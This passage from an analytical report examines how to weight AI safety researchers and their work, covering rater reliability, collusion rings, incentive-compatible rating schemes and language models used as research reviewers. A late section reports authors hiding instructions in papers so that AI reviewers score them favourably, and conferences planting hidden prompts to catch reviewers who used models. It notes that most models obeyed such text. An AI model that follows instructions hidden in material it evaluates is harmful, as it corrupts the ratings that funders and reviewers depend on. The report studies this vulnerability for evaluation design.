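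Other evidence about the same trainees does little to settle which it is. In *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, reviewers' grades for trainees' research plans correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts, and did not predict publications. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that information from the application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings, in samples of 55 to 67 people. These low figures could mean that ratings are noisy, that grades and ratings measure different things, or that admission had already removed most of the differences between trainees. For example, a coding test predicted who got into MATS but had almost no relationship with later ratings, as one would expect if people with low scores rarely got in.

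Mentors in different subfields also looked for different strengths when choosing among applicants. Those in interpretability placed most weight on mathematics and research skill, while those in oversight and control preferred software engineering and soft skills. A researcher may therefore be above average on one agenda and below average on another, so one who changes agenda needs a new skill weight as well as a new relevance weight.

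### Empirical and conceptual research

How much to trust a rating also depends on the type of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith asks whether people could check alignment research that AI systems produce. He says people can evaluate empirical research fairly well, but conceptual research less well. Experiments can test an empirical claim, whereas a conceptual claim, such as an argument about why a future system might deceive its developers, often rests on reasoning that experts still dispute after years of debate.

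The NeurIPS results show limits to how well researchers can judge each other's work. Most machine-learning papers contain experiments or proofs, and the two committees caught flawed methods and incorrect proofs, though sometimes only one committee noticed the problem. They also disagreed about how much a sound result was worth. For empirical work, an analyst can reasonably ask roughly five independent specialists to rate whether the result holds and how difficult it was to get, and use the average rating as evidence of skill. With ρ = 0.25, the average of five ratings has a reliability of 0.63.

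For conceptual work, extra raters may add much less. People who share a set of assumptions can agree closely about which arguments are strong, while people outside the group reject the assumptions. Recruiting a few raters from each school of thought would be more useful than recruiting many from one, and it would help to ask each rater which premises they accept. The quality weight should have a wide range until the argument has persuaded people who did not already share its premises.

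Relevance is usually a conceptual question, even when the research is empirical. Suppose a team shows that a new monitoring method catches an AI system trying to cheat on a test. Other researchers can rerun the experiment and judge how skilful the work was. But whether the method would still work on a far more capable system depends on arguments about what such a system would be like. Ratings of empirical work are therefore better evidence of *s* than of *r*.

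The 2025 expert survey fits this picture only partly. All five areas with the most agreement involved evaluation, monitoring or detection, where success is relatively easy to define. But the areas with the most disagreement were mainly practical, such as building verifiable AI systems and securing data centres. Embedded agency, a highly conceptual agenda about agents that are part of the world they reason about, was not among the ten most disputed. However, respondents chose which categories to rate, so people who think that agenda is hopeless probably skipped it.

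### Two camps behind one average

An average can hide a dispute. In the same survey, seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, a branch of interpretability. Their mean rating was 3.43, between "neutral" and "agree", with a variance of 2.95. Only two sets of seven whole-number ratings fit those figures: (5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1) and (5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1). In either case, four or five raters thought the work was important, two or three thought it was not, and nobody was neutral.

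Such a split can change what a donor should do. Suppose 80 people work on agenda X and 20 on agenda Y, all equally skilled. Half the raters (camp A) give X a weight of 1 and Y a weight of 0.1, and the other half (camp B) reverse these weights. Returns are logarithmic, so the value of adding one researcher is her weight divided by total effective effort. The table shows these values multiplied by 1,000.

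| | Camp A | Camp B | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of an X researcher | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Weight of a Y researcher | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Effective effort | 82 | 28 | 55 |
| Value of one more X researcher | 12.2 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Value of one more Y researcher | 1.2 | 35.7 | 10 |

A donor who thinks each camp has an even chance of being right should average the values in the bottom two rows, which gives 7.9 for X and 18.5 for Y. Y's average is more than twice as high because, if camp B is right, hardly anyone is doing useful work and one more person makes a large difference. Averaging the weights instead makes X and Y look equally good.

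Separate weights also let each donor apply her own opinion of the camps. In this example, she should prefer X only if she is at least 75% confident in camp A, a threshold she couldn't work out from the averaged weights.

O'Brien and colleagues published the variance next to the mean for the most and least disputed areas, which at least warns readers that raters may be split. To find out who disagrees with whom, an analyst needs each person to rate several agendas, so she can check whether people who favour one agenda also tend to dismiss another. Most respondents to the 2025 survey rated only a small part of the list.

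The analyst should also define the camps before she sees the ratings, for example by asking each rater which route to a catastrophe is most likely. If she instead groups raters by the ratings they gave, she can mistake chance differences for real camps. When ten raters' scores differ only by chance, the average of the top five will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the bottom five.

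## Reputation, collusion and strategic rating

An analyst who collects ratings from researchers can give more weight to raters whose own work has a good reputation. But in a field without clear results, that reputation also comes from colleagues' ratings, and people who know that ratings affect money or status have reasons to distort them.

### Proven research and respected research

The surest sign that research is good is that it works. When an aircraft flies or a vaccine stops an outbreak, people who dismissed the idea can see that they were wrong. AI alignment research has not yet had such a test, so calling an alignment paper good means predicting that it will help. Calling its author a good researcher largely means that respected people make the same prediction, and those people are themselves respected mostly because of earlier judgements of this kind.

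This picture may overstate the role of reputation, since people can also agree because they have followed an argument. If two people multiply the same numbers and get different answers, they can go through the steps together, regardless of who is more respected. On this view, the real evidence is careful argument about why a line of work would help, and a field that relies on reputation instead has gone wrong. But few claims about alignment are as easy to check as a multiplication, because many steps in the arguments for them can't be tested yet. Researchers who lack the time to work through every step also rely on the opinions of people they trust.

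A panel's reliability depends heavily on how much its raters defer to others. Five raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.25 reach a combined 0.63 only if they judge independently. If three of the five repeat the view of a leading figure outside the panel, the panel is equivalent to about 2.3 independent raters and its reliability falls to 0.43, even though the ratings would look more consistent. An analyst can easily check for deference by asking raters what they have read and why they reached their view.

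### Standing as an eigenvector

Let *R*<sub>ji</sub> be the rating that researcher *j* receives from rater *i*. If each rating counts in proportion to the rater's own standing *v*<sub>i</sub>, then

$$v_j = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i R_{ji}\,v_i$$

Standing appears on both sides of the equation, so the analyst calculates it in rounds, starting with equal weights for everyone. In each round, the analyst adds up the weighted ratings and uses the totals as the next round's weights, stopping when the proportions no longer change. The result is the leading eigenvector of the ratings matrix, and λ is the factor by which the totals grow in each round. Google's PageRank similarly ranks web pages by giving more weight to links from important pages.

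Suppose four people rate one another's work out of 10. Everyone thinks Iris and Jon deserve a 6 and Kim and Lee deserve a 4.

| What Kim and Lee do | Standing of Iris and Jon (each) | Standing of Kim and Lee (each) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate honestly | 29% | 21% |
| Give each other 10 | 25% | 25% |
| Give each other 10, and Iris and Jon 2 | 17% | 33% |

The bottom row can be checked by giving Iris and Jon a standing of 1 and Kim and Lee a standing of 2. Iris's total is then 6 × 1 from Jon plus 2 × 2 each from Kim and Lee, or 14. Kim's is 4 from Iris, 4 from Jon and 10 × 2 from Lee, or 28. These totals are in the same 1:2 proportion as the weights, so further rounds don't change the shares. With equal votes, the shares in this row would be 18% and 32%. In such a small group, the inflated and deflated ratings cause almost all the distortion, and weighting by standing adds only a little.

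The effect shrinks in a larger field if ratings have a ceiling and everyone rates everyone else. Among 300 people, half of whom deserve a 6 and half a 4, two of the weaker researchers who gave each other 10 would raise their standing by 0.4%, compared with 18% in the group of four. But nobody can rate 299 colleagues, and the median applicant to be a MATS mentor had four ratings. If one of four raters gives a friend 10 instead of 4, the friend's average rises from 4 to 5.5 however large the field is.

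A larger field gives even less protection when each rater has a fixed total to divide, as each page does in PageRank. Suppose 300 equally good researchers each split 100 points among their colleagues. As in the usual version of PageRank, 85% of standing comes from these points and the other 15% is divided equally. Two people who give all their points to each other end up with 6.4 times the average standing, because the standing that one passes on comes back from the other. Together they hold only 4% of the total, so a donor's estimate of effective effort would hardly change, but a funder looking for the ten best people in the field would choose both of them.

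Weighting ratings by the rater's standing also magnifies the effect of honest disagreement. Suppose a field has camps of 60 and 40 people, who all rate their own camp's work at 8 and the other camp's at 2. With equal votes, a member of the smaller camp has 78% of the standing of a member of the larger one. With eigenvector weights, this falls to 58%, and it would fall to zero if the camps rated each other's work at zero. The gap comes from the camps' sizes, not from which camp is right.

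Newcomers then have a reason to adopt the larger camp's views. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* models this pressure as a simple game and finds that the cost of conformity grows with the size of the group. It suggests adding prediction competitions to peer review, so that people can also gain recognition by being right. In AI safety, contestants could predict which monitoring method will catch the most misbehaviour in a planned experiment. An unpopular camp could then win respect for its empirical claims, though not for its view of what will eventually prevent a catastrophe.

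### Votes that grow with reputation

Some forums where AI safety researchers publish already weight votes by reputation. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, the weight depends on a user's karma, a running total of the votes on their posts and comments. An ordinary vote is worth 1 point from a new user and 2 points from someone with 1,000 karma. Users can also cast a strong vote, whose value rises much further with karma.

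| Karma | Points for a strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

On this scale, a user with 100 times the karma of another may have only about twice the voting weight, whereas 100 times the standing in the earlier eigenvector formula gives 100 times the influence. The flatter scale limits how far early leaders can entrench themselves. Karma still does not measure research skill, because a popular comment on forum policy can earn as much of it as a proof.

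Supporters of weighted votes point out that without them, whoever turns up when a post becomes popular can decide its score. Critics dislike the power that weighting gives insiders. In the discussion of *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, an Effective Altruism Forum reader objected to insiders having up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders. The real gap was smaller, because nobody on that forum had reached 25,000 karma at the time, and below that level a strong vote is worth at most 9 points on LessWrong's scale. A 9-point vote still equals nine newcomers' ordinary votes, and it can make up most of the score on a technical post that few people read.

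LessWrong also holds an annual review, in which users vote on posts that are at least a year old. The delay lets voters consider whether anyone has used or refuted the work. To test weighted voting, someone could recalculate the original scores with equal votes and see whether the weighted or equal-vote scores better predict the review's results, preferably counting only reviewers who had not voted the first time. Even if the weighted scores were clearly better predictors, the result would be hard to interpret, because a post's early score affects how many people read it and remember it a year later.

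### Evidence of strategic rating

In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) tested in a laboratory whether competition makes reviewers less fair. Balietti describes the set-up in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*. In each round, the 144 participants drew pictures on a computer, submitted them to one of several exhibitions and scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10. Every picture accepted by an exhibition earned a fixed sum in one version of the experiment, while successful artists shared the reward in the other.

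When participants had to share the reward, many reviewers deliberately gave low scores to people who had chosen the same exhibition, and reviewers agreed less with one another. Competition also raised the rejection rate, but 23,627 online evaluations by outside raters helped to show that this did not improve the average quality of the exhibited work, because more good pictures were rejected too. The one benefit of competition was that the pictures became more varied. Grants from a fixed budget resemble the shared reward, so a funder should expect some marking down if applicants score one another. The size of the effect may differ, since researchers have reputations to protect and care about their subject, which may not be true of participants in a drawing game.

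Replacing scores with rankings makes it harder to cheat well, but people can learn an effective strategy from a few rounds of feedback. In *Catch Me if I Can*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) told 55 students to manipulate their rankings of other players in a game. Each player had a number from 1 to 20 representing the quality of her work. In the first round, about half of those with an identifiable strategy simply reversed the true order, which on average gained them nothing. By the fourth round, 96% had settled on a better method, ranking their closest competitors at the bottom and players far above or below them at the top. The experiment doesn't show how often people cheat, because the students were following instructions.

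Stelmakh and colleagues also built a statistical test for rankings that help the rater's own work more than chance would. It detected the fourth-round manipulation 100% of the time with honest rankings from an outside source, and 1% of the time without them. A teacher can provide such rankings for homework, but in AI safety almost everyone who could provide them also has work in the comparison.

In Communications of the ACM in 2021, the computer scientist Michael Littman described a collusion ring at a conference on AI and machine learning. Its members told one another the titles of their anonymous submissions, hid their conflicts of interest and asked to review those papers. They then wrote glowing reviews, and sometimes sent threatening emails to honest reviewers they had identified. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* reports that three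 conferences in 2019 had found evidence of such practices, and that Littman had since heard allegations of similar corruption in the review of American science grants. Nobody knows how common these rings are, because successful ones go undetected.

Collusion is hard to detect, even in large conferences. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) examines reviewers' requests to review particular papers in two realistic datasets. In one, colluders could get assigned to up to 30% of the other colluders' papers without existing algorithms detecting them. In *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026), Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues instead delete a suspected group's reviews, recalculate which papers are accepted, and check whether the group's own papers lose more than they would if the reviews of a random group of the same size were deleted. They had no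 confirmed cases, so they tested the method by adding simulated rings to real conference data.

The method needs an honest majority to define normal behaviour, and a specialism with ten people may not have one. In a divided field, comparing a suspected group with random groups may also cast suspicion on honest colleagues. People who share a view of what matters tend to rate one another's work above outsiders' work, so they may look suspicious next to a random group drawn from both camps. An analyst could respond to an unusual pattern by bringing in more raters, but it would be unfair to treat the pattern as proof of cheating.

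A conference can also try to prevent rings by controlling who reviews whom. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible (2021)* studies how to assign reviewers without creating a cycle, in which each person reviews the next and the last reviews the first. A small field can ban direct swaps fairly easily. Among 20 people, each could have up to nine raters without any two people rating each other. Removing every cycle is impossible if everyone both gives and receives ratings, because tracing back from a person to one of her raters, then to one of that rater's raters, and so on, must eventually reach someone already passed. To avoid cycles, the organiser would need at least one rater whose own work is not being rated.

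### Impartial selection

Under an impartial selection rule, the ratings a person gives cannot affect whether she is selected. A simple version divides the field into two halves at random. Each half rates only the other, and the funder promises in advance to choose the same number of people from each. A rater then gains nothing by marking someone down, because the people she rates are competing for different places.

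This protection reduces accuracy somewhat. Stelmakh and colleagues note that impartial rules use the ratings less efficiently and that reviewers may put in less effort when their answers cannot help them. The fixed quotas also cause errors. Suppose a funder wants the best four of 20 people and takes two from each half. Even with perfect ratings, the best four will be split evenly only 42% of the time, and the other 58% of the time the funder will miss at least one of them.

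The rule also assumes that people care only about their own result and act alone. Two friends in opposite halves can still trade high ratings, and Rabinovitz and colleagues point out that rules of this type do not handle groups. An organiser who knows the friendships could put close collaborators in the same half, where they cannot rate each other. But in a field with two camps, this would tend to put each camp in its own half, so everyone would be rated by rivals. Giving each half a fixed share of the money at least stops either camp from taking the other's budget.

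### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 to reward honest answers to questions that nobody can check. Each person gives her own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. Someone who answers *k* scores

$$\ln\frac{x_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_m x_m \ln\frac{y_m}{x_m}$$

where *x* is the actual share of people giving an answer, *y* is her prediction of that share and *ȳ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first term rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second is a penalty for inaccurate predictions, and is zero if hers were perfect.

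Suppose ten people say whether an agenda is useful. Four say yes and expect 35% of the group to say yes. Six say no and expect 20% to say yes.

| | The four who say yes | The six who say no |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the answer | 0.47 | −0.20 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Total | 0.46 | −0.31 |

"Yes" wins even though only 40% of the group gave it, because the average prediction was 25%. Answering honestly is the better strategy because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about what others think. Someone who finds the agenda useful will usually expect more people to say "yes" than a sceptic would, so she has reason to think "yes" is the answer the rest of the group is most likely to underestimate.

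Prelec's proof requires a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs, differ only in their private impressions and do not coordinate. Ten specialists who know one another violate all of these conditions. If the four supporters agreed to predict that only 1% would say yes, they would lower the average prediction and raise their own scores from 0.46 to 0.72. Even without collusion, if everyone already knows that the group splits four to six, everyone predicts 40%, all the scores are zero and honesty is no longer rewarded.

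The truth serum also only encourages people to say what they believe. A group that learned the same mistaken assumption in graduate school will report it honestly and score well. The method is more useful for finding out whether raters privately doubt an agenda they praise in public, and for that the organiser should survey a wide group anonymously.

### Authors' rankings of their own work

Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, designed the isotonic mechanism to use what authors know about their own papers. An author ranks her submissions before seeing the reviews. The mechanism then adjusts the reviewers' scores to fit her ranking, keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible. If four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3 but their author ranks the third above the second, the adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

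*A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism* (Su 2022) proves that an author does best by ranking her own papers honestly if three conditions hold. She must know the true order of her papers. The reviewers' errors must follow the same pattern for each paper, so that none is more likely than another to get a lucky score. And each extra point in a paper's score must be worth at least as much to her as the one before, as when an award brings far more attention than an ordinary acceptance.

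The last condition matters because a false ranking pulls scores together. Suppose the papers that scored 7 and 4 deserved those scores, but the author ranks the second above the first. Both then get 5.5. If a paper's value to her is the square of its score, lying reduces her total from 65 (7² + 4²) to 60.5 (5.5² + 5.5²). But if the conference accepts everything above 5, lying gets both papers accepted instead of one.

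*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the mechanism on real ICML reviews. The team collected rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 papers, and told them that their answers would not affect any decision. For each paper, the team adjusted the score of one randomly chosen review and compared it with the average of the paper's other reviews. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error from 2.57 to between 1.97 and 2.07, depending on how the team combined co-authors' rankings. This comparison understates the benefit because the other reviews contain errors too. With about two other reviews per paper, the best version probably removed around a third of the real error, as much as adding half a reviewer would.

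Authors' rankings also contain information that reviewers miss. Su and Su report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that papers ranked highest by their authors received twice as many citations over 16 months as those ranked lowest. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been their authors' first choice. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers (2025)* reports that the conference had rejected seven of the 22. However, many authors ranked only a few papers, so many of these papers would have come first by chance. Authors may also promote their favourites more, which would raise citations even if the authors had no special insight into quality.

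Authors may rank papers differently when the rankings have consequences. In the 2023 trial, only 59% said they would probably give the same ranking if it affected decisions. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that a supervisor might favour a graduating student's paper, and that authors could learn to game the system over several years. At ICML 2026, area chairs could therefore see that a paper's adjusted and original scores differed, but not which was higher. Su and colleagues were also running a randomised experiment there to test whether authors with longer lists benefit more, and said in May that they expected to report the findings later in the year.

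The mechanism's basic limitation for quality weights is that an author's ranking of her own work cannot change her average score, because the adjusted scores always have the same total as the original ones (22 in the four-paper example).

The adjustment also fails to remove an error that all the reviewers share. If they undervalue everything on an agenda by two points, its authors can still rank their papers honestly, but the adjusted scores will be two points too low on average. If an author works on both a popular agenda and an unpopular one, the errors no longer follow the same pattern across her papers, and Su's proof does not cover her. She may do better by ranking her papers out of order, even if she knows exactly which is best.

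## Language models as raters of research

Asking colleagues for ratings takes time from a few busy specialists, most of whom have their own research in the comparison. A language model has no research of its own to promote and can read a paper in minutes. An analyst could have it rate a whole field, including the forum posts and company reports that citation databases miss.

### From a prompt to a score

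Usually the analyst gives the model a rubric and a paper. Mike Thelwall uses as his rubric the official reviewer guidance for the Research Excellence Framework (REF), Britain's national assessment of university research. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026), he had models write a short report on each article and give one to four stars for rigour, originality and significance, then an overall score. He submitted each article five times and averaged the overall scores, because identical prompts can produce different answers.

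Model scores tend to cluster around one value, according to *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025), so researchers mostly test whether a model ranks papers correctly. A quality weight must also reflect how much more one paper is worth than another. Suppose a model places one paper at the 80th percentile and another at the 40th. If the papers' values are lognormal with a standard deviation of 1.2 in natural logarithms, the first is worth 3.7 times as much as the second. If the standard deviation is 2.5, it is worth about 15 times as much, and the percentiles cannot show which standard deviation is right.

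Pairwise comparison, as in Sempere's experiments, gives ratios directly, and the analyst can fit the answers with the regression that Moss used for human raters. A model can compare thousands of pairs, though the analyst should present each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour an answer for its position. The analyst can also ask the model to forecast what a human panel will say. These forecasts can be checked, but a model, like a human forecaster, can score well by predicting the panel's prejudices.

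### Agreement with human scores

The largest tests compare model scores with REF results. *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 mini's scores for 107,212 British articles tracked departments' official scores better than citations did in 31 of 34 fields, with correlations of up to 0.905.

That figure is weaker evidence about single papers than it seems. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) explains that the REF does not release scores for individual articles, so Thelwall had to use departmental averages, and averaging removes much of the model's error. Suppose a model's scores correlate with experts' scores at only 0.4 for single articles, each department has 50 articles, and a tenth of the variation in quality is between departments. The departmental averages would then correlate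 at 0.73. Averaging therefore helps when estimating a whole field's effective effort, unless the model misjudges every paper on an agenda in the same way.

ChatGPT's scores agree better with experts' judgments when it is given only the title and abstract than when it is given the full text. This suggests that its scores depend heavily on how authors describe their work, which they can easily change.

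The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate economics and social-science papers publicly, so a model's ratings of individual papers can be compared with the experts' ratings. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro the same rubric as the experts and ran it once on each of 45 papers.

| Rating | Correlation between two experts | Correlation between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average |
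|---|---|---|
| Overall, by rank | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Overall, by actual score | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Methods, by rank | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Global relevance, by rank | 0.13 | 0.43 |

The average of two people's ratings is easier to match than one person's. Correcting for this, Klotzbücher and colleagues lower the model's 0.52 to 0.44, about the same as a second expert. But on the measure in the second row, which depends on the distances between scores, the humans do better even without the correction. GPT-5 Pro's ratings were closer to the middle of the scale than the humans' and 6.4 points higher on average. The model is therefore a weaker substitute for an expert here than the rank correlation suggests.

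Global relevance is the criterion closest to *r*. The two experts' ratings of it correlated at only 0.13, so even a perfect measure of their shared view could correlate with their average rating at no more than about 0.47. The model's ratings correlated with that average at 0.43, which is near the limit, so the model may have captured most of the little that the experts agreed on. With 45 papers, each of these correlations has a standard error of about 0.15.

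In tests on machine-learning papers, language models again agreed broadly with human judgments but distinguished poorly among the best papers. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. All three rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but none rated the papers chosen for talks above the other accepted papers. Human reviewers rated the talk papers higher, but their ratings had helped decide which papers were chosen. The NeurIPS committees of 2021 also agreed on hardly any of their top choices, so the distinction the models missed may be mostly noise.

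Raters also differ in how generously they score. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers gave ICLR papers an average of 4.3 out of 10, a GPT model gave 6.8, and a Llama model and a Qwen model each gave 7.9. If an analyst rated two research agendas with different models, the gap in scores would mainly reflect the difference between the models.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the biggest live trial, which added a clearly labelled machine review, without scores, to each of 22,977 papers at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, for less than $1 per paper. The system checked a paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages, then criticised and revised its own draft. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members preferred the machine reviews on six of nine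 criteria, by the widest margin for spotting technical errors. They also thought the machine reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues, and 49% of committee respondents said they missed points that a human would probably have caught. The respondents volunteered and knew which reviews came from a machine. The trial supports using models to find mistakes, which is evidence about *s*, but setting a weight also depends heavily on deciding which mistakes matter.

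### Choosing experiments and judging relevance

Models would be of limited use if they could only imitate reviewers, but some evidence suggests that they can also judge which research will work, as measured by results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 20 models on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them on one processor for up to 40 hours. At least two of 24 experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt served as the standard for the models.

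Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. It needed roughly 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best expert 40 hours. A run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so tests of GPT-5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 probably understate how well current models can judge technical work.

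In a second test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Guessing that the last score would repeat gave an error of 0.61 on Jaffe and Sherburn's scale, and random variation between runs meant that the error could not fall below about 0.21. The best models' error was about halfway between those two figures. Such predictions could help an analyst estimate how much an experiment taught people, since a result that a model could predict usually adds less than a surprising one.

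None of this shows that a model can set *r*. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but they measured only the last two. Every task came with a fixed problem and an agreed score. When they hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models could still guess at the hidden rule by building their own tests, whereas people who disagree about how AI might cause a catastrophe disagree about what the rule should be. A model could be far better than any human at raising a benchmark score without having any special insight into whether the benchmark matters.

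### Topic, wording and reputation

Agreement with human reviewers is an imperfect test of validity, because a model that copies reviewers' shared prejudices will also agree with them. Models also favour different topics. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall had two models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life sciences journals. GPT-OSS-120B gave high scores to work on viruses, genes and cells and low scores to surveys and studies of patients or students. This may reflect real differences in quality. But Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to machine-learning research, and since both models scored the same articles, at least one must be biased.

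The prompt can also bias scores toward one school of thought. Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025), in *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, asked ChatGPT to score 1,490 sociology articles, sometimes as a neutral reviewer and sometimes as a follower of one school. ChatGPT scored a school's work only slightly higher as a follower than as a neutral reviewer. When the prompt also told it to oppose the rival school, that school's articles scored substantially lower in some cases. An AI safety rubric that rewards "rigorous experiments" could similarly build in a preference for empirical over conceptual research. An analyst could make use of this bias by running one prompt for each camp and reporting separate weights, if members of each camp first confirm that the model represents their views fairly.

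Wording can affect a language model's rating even when the content is the same. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers. All six reviewing models favoured the confident version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored it higher for 40% of the papers and lower for 6%, and would have accepted 21% of the papers only in that version. It made little difference whether the English resembled a native speaker's.

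Most of the confidence effect seems to be a penalty for hedging. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and all six models gave them lower scores. Only two models scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. An ordinary machine-learning author would therefore gain little from sounding bolder, but someone who writes carefully qualified arguments about future AI systems could lose a lot.

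Fame can have a similar effect. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites research in which models rating economics papers favoured well-known economists, men and authors from elite institutions. Removing names should help, but when only 20 people work on an agenda, a model may recognise the author from the ideas.

Using models to rate AI safety research creates a conflict of interest, because several of the companies that make the best models also publish safety research. Earlier studies cited by Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that models tend to prefer text from their own family. A model can easily end up judging its own family's work. *TasteVal*, for example, used an auditor based on Opus 5.5 to look for cheating in every run, including those by Opus 5.5, where it flagged none of the final submissions. People checked the submissions it flagged, which would not reveal any that it missed, though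 there is no sign that it missed any.

An analyst could test whether models favour their own developers' papers by having Claude, GPT and Gemini rate safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with names removed. If Claude rates Anthropic's papers higher relative to the others than GPT and Gemini do, the papers' quality cannot explain the difference, because all three models rated the same papers. The difference could still arise because models give higher ratings to prose like their own, if the companies draft papers with their own models.

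### Many runs and few opinions

Averaging repeated runs of one model reduces random variation, but unlike consulting more raters, it can't offset a bias that all the runs share. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review the same papers ten times, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.49. Averaging five runs would cut that to 0.22, and averaging a hundred would cut it to 0.05. Cautious versions of the papers scored about 0.4 points lower than confident ones, and averaging a hundred runs would not remove that gap.

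Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority of 100 people. If the errors of *k* raters have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent raters. Here φ was 0.39, so nine models were worth 2.2. However many similar models joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better.

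Rating research is a different task, so φ, the correlation between raters' errors, could be higher or lower. If a single rater has a reliability of 0.25, nine independent raters would together reach 0.75, but nine whose shared errors make them equivalent to 2.2 independent raters would reach only 0.42. Runs of one model probably share even more of their errors. At φ = 0.8, no number of runs would be equivalent to more than 1.25 independent raters.

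### Hidden instructions in papers

Authors can also put instructions to the model in their papers. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that in 2025 journalists found 17 preprints with instructions, hidden from human readers, for AI reviewers to be favourable. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025). ICML called the practice scientific misconduct, even where the conference bans reviewers from using language models, and compared it to offering a bribe to someone who is not supposed to take one (statement reproduced in Willison 2025).

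Conferences then used the same trick to catch reviewers who used language models. ICML 2026 hid an instruction in every submission that asked a model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models, and that the conference rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers. NeurIPS 2026 did something similar, and one of its reviewers told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that he had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden text.

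In ICML's tests, most models obeyed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Models might be more likely to resist a request to inflate a score than a harmless request to include a phrase, but an analyst should not count on it. Giving the model only what a human reader would see, for example by converting each page to an image, would remove invisible text, but authors could still learn which visible phrases raise scores.

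Undeclared use of models also makes human scores a less reliable standard. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed ICML 2026 reviewers for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, and 22.5% of respondents who were banned from using models said they had used one anyway. Allowing limited use had almost no effect on scores in their randomised experiment. But if some reviewers copy a model's opinion, part of the measured agreement between models and humans is agreement between model outputs.

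### A trial on AI safety research

The tests described here used social-science papers, general machine-learning work and articles from British universities. None measured whether a model can accurately estimate how much a piece of AI safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

A useful trial would include forum posts and company reports as well as papers, all published after the models' training data ends, so that the data doesn't show how people received them. Specialists from at least two camps, working without a model, would rate each work as a multiple of one reference work. Models from several developers would rate the works on the same scale, using prompts fixed in advance. Some works should also appear in a more hedged version, to measure how much hedging lowers the ratings. Raters could also predict checkable events, such as whether an independent team reproduces a result within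 two years, to provide a standard other than opinion.

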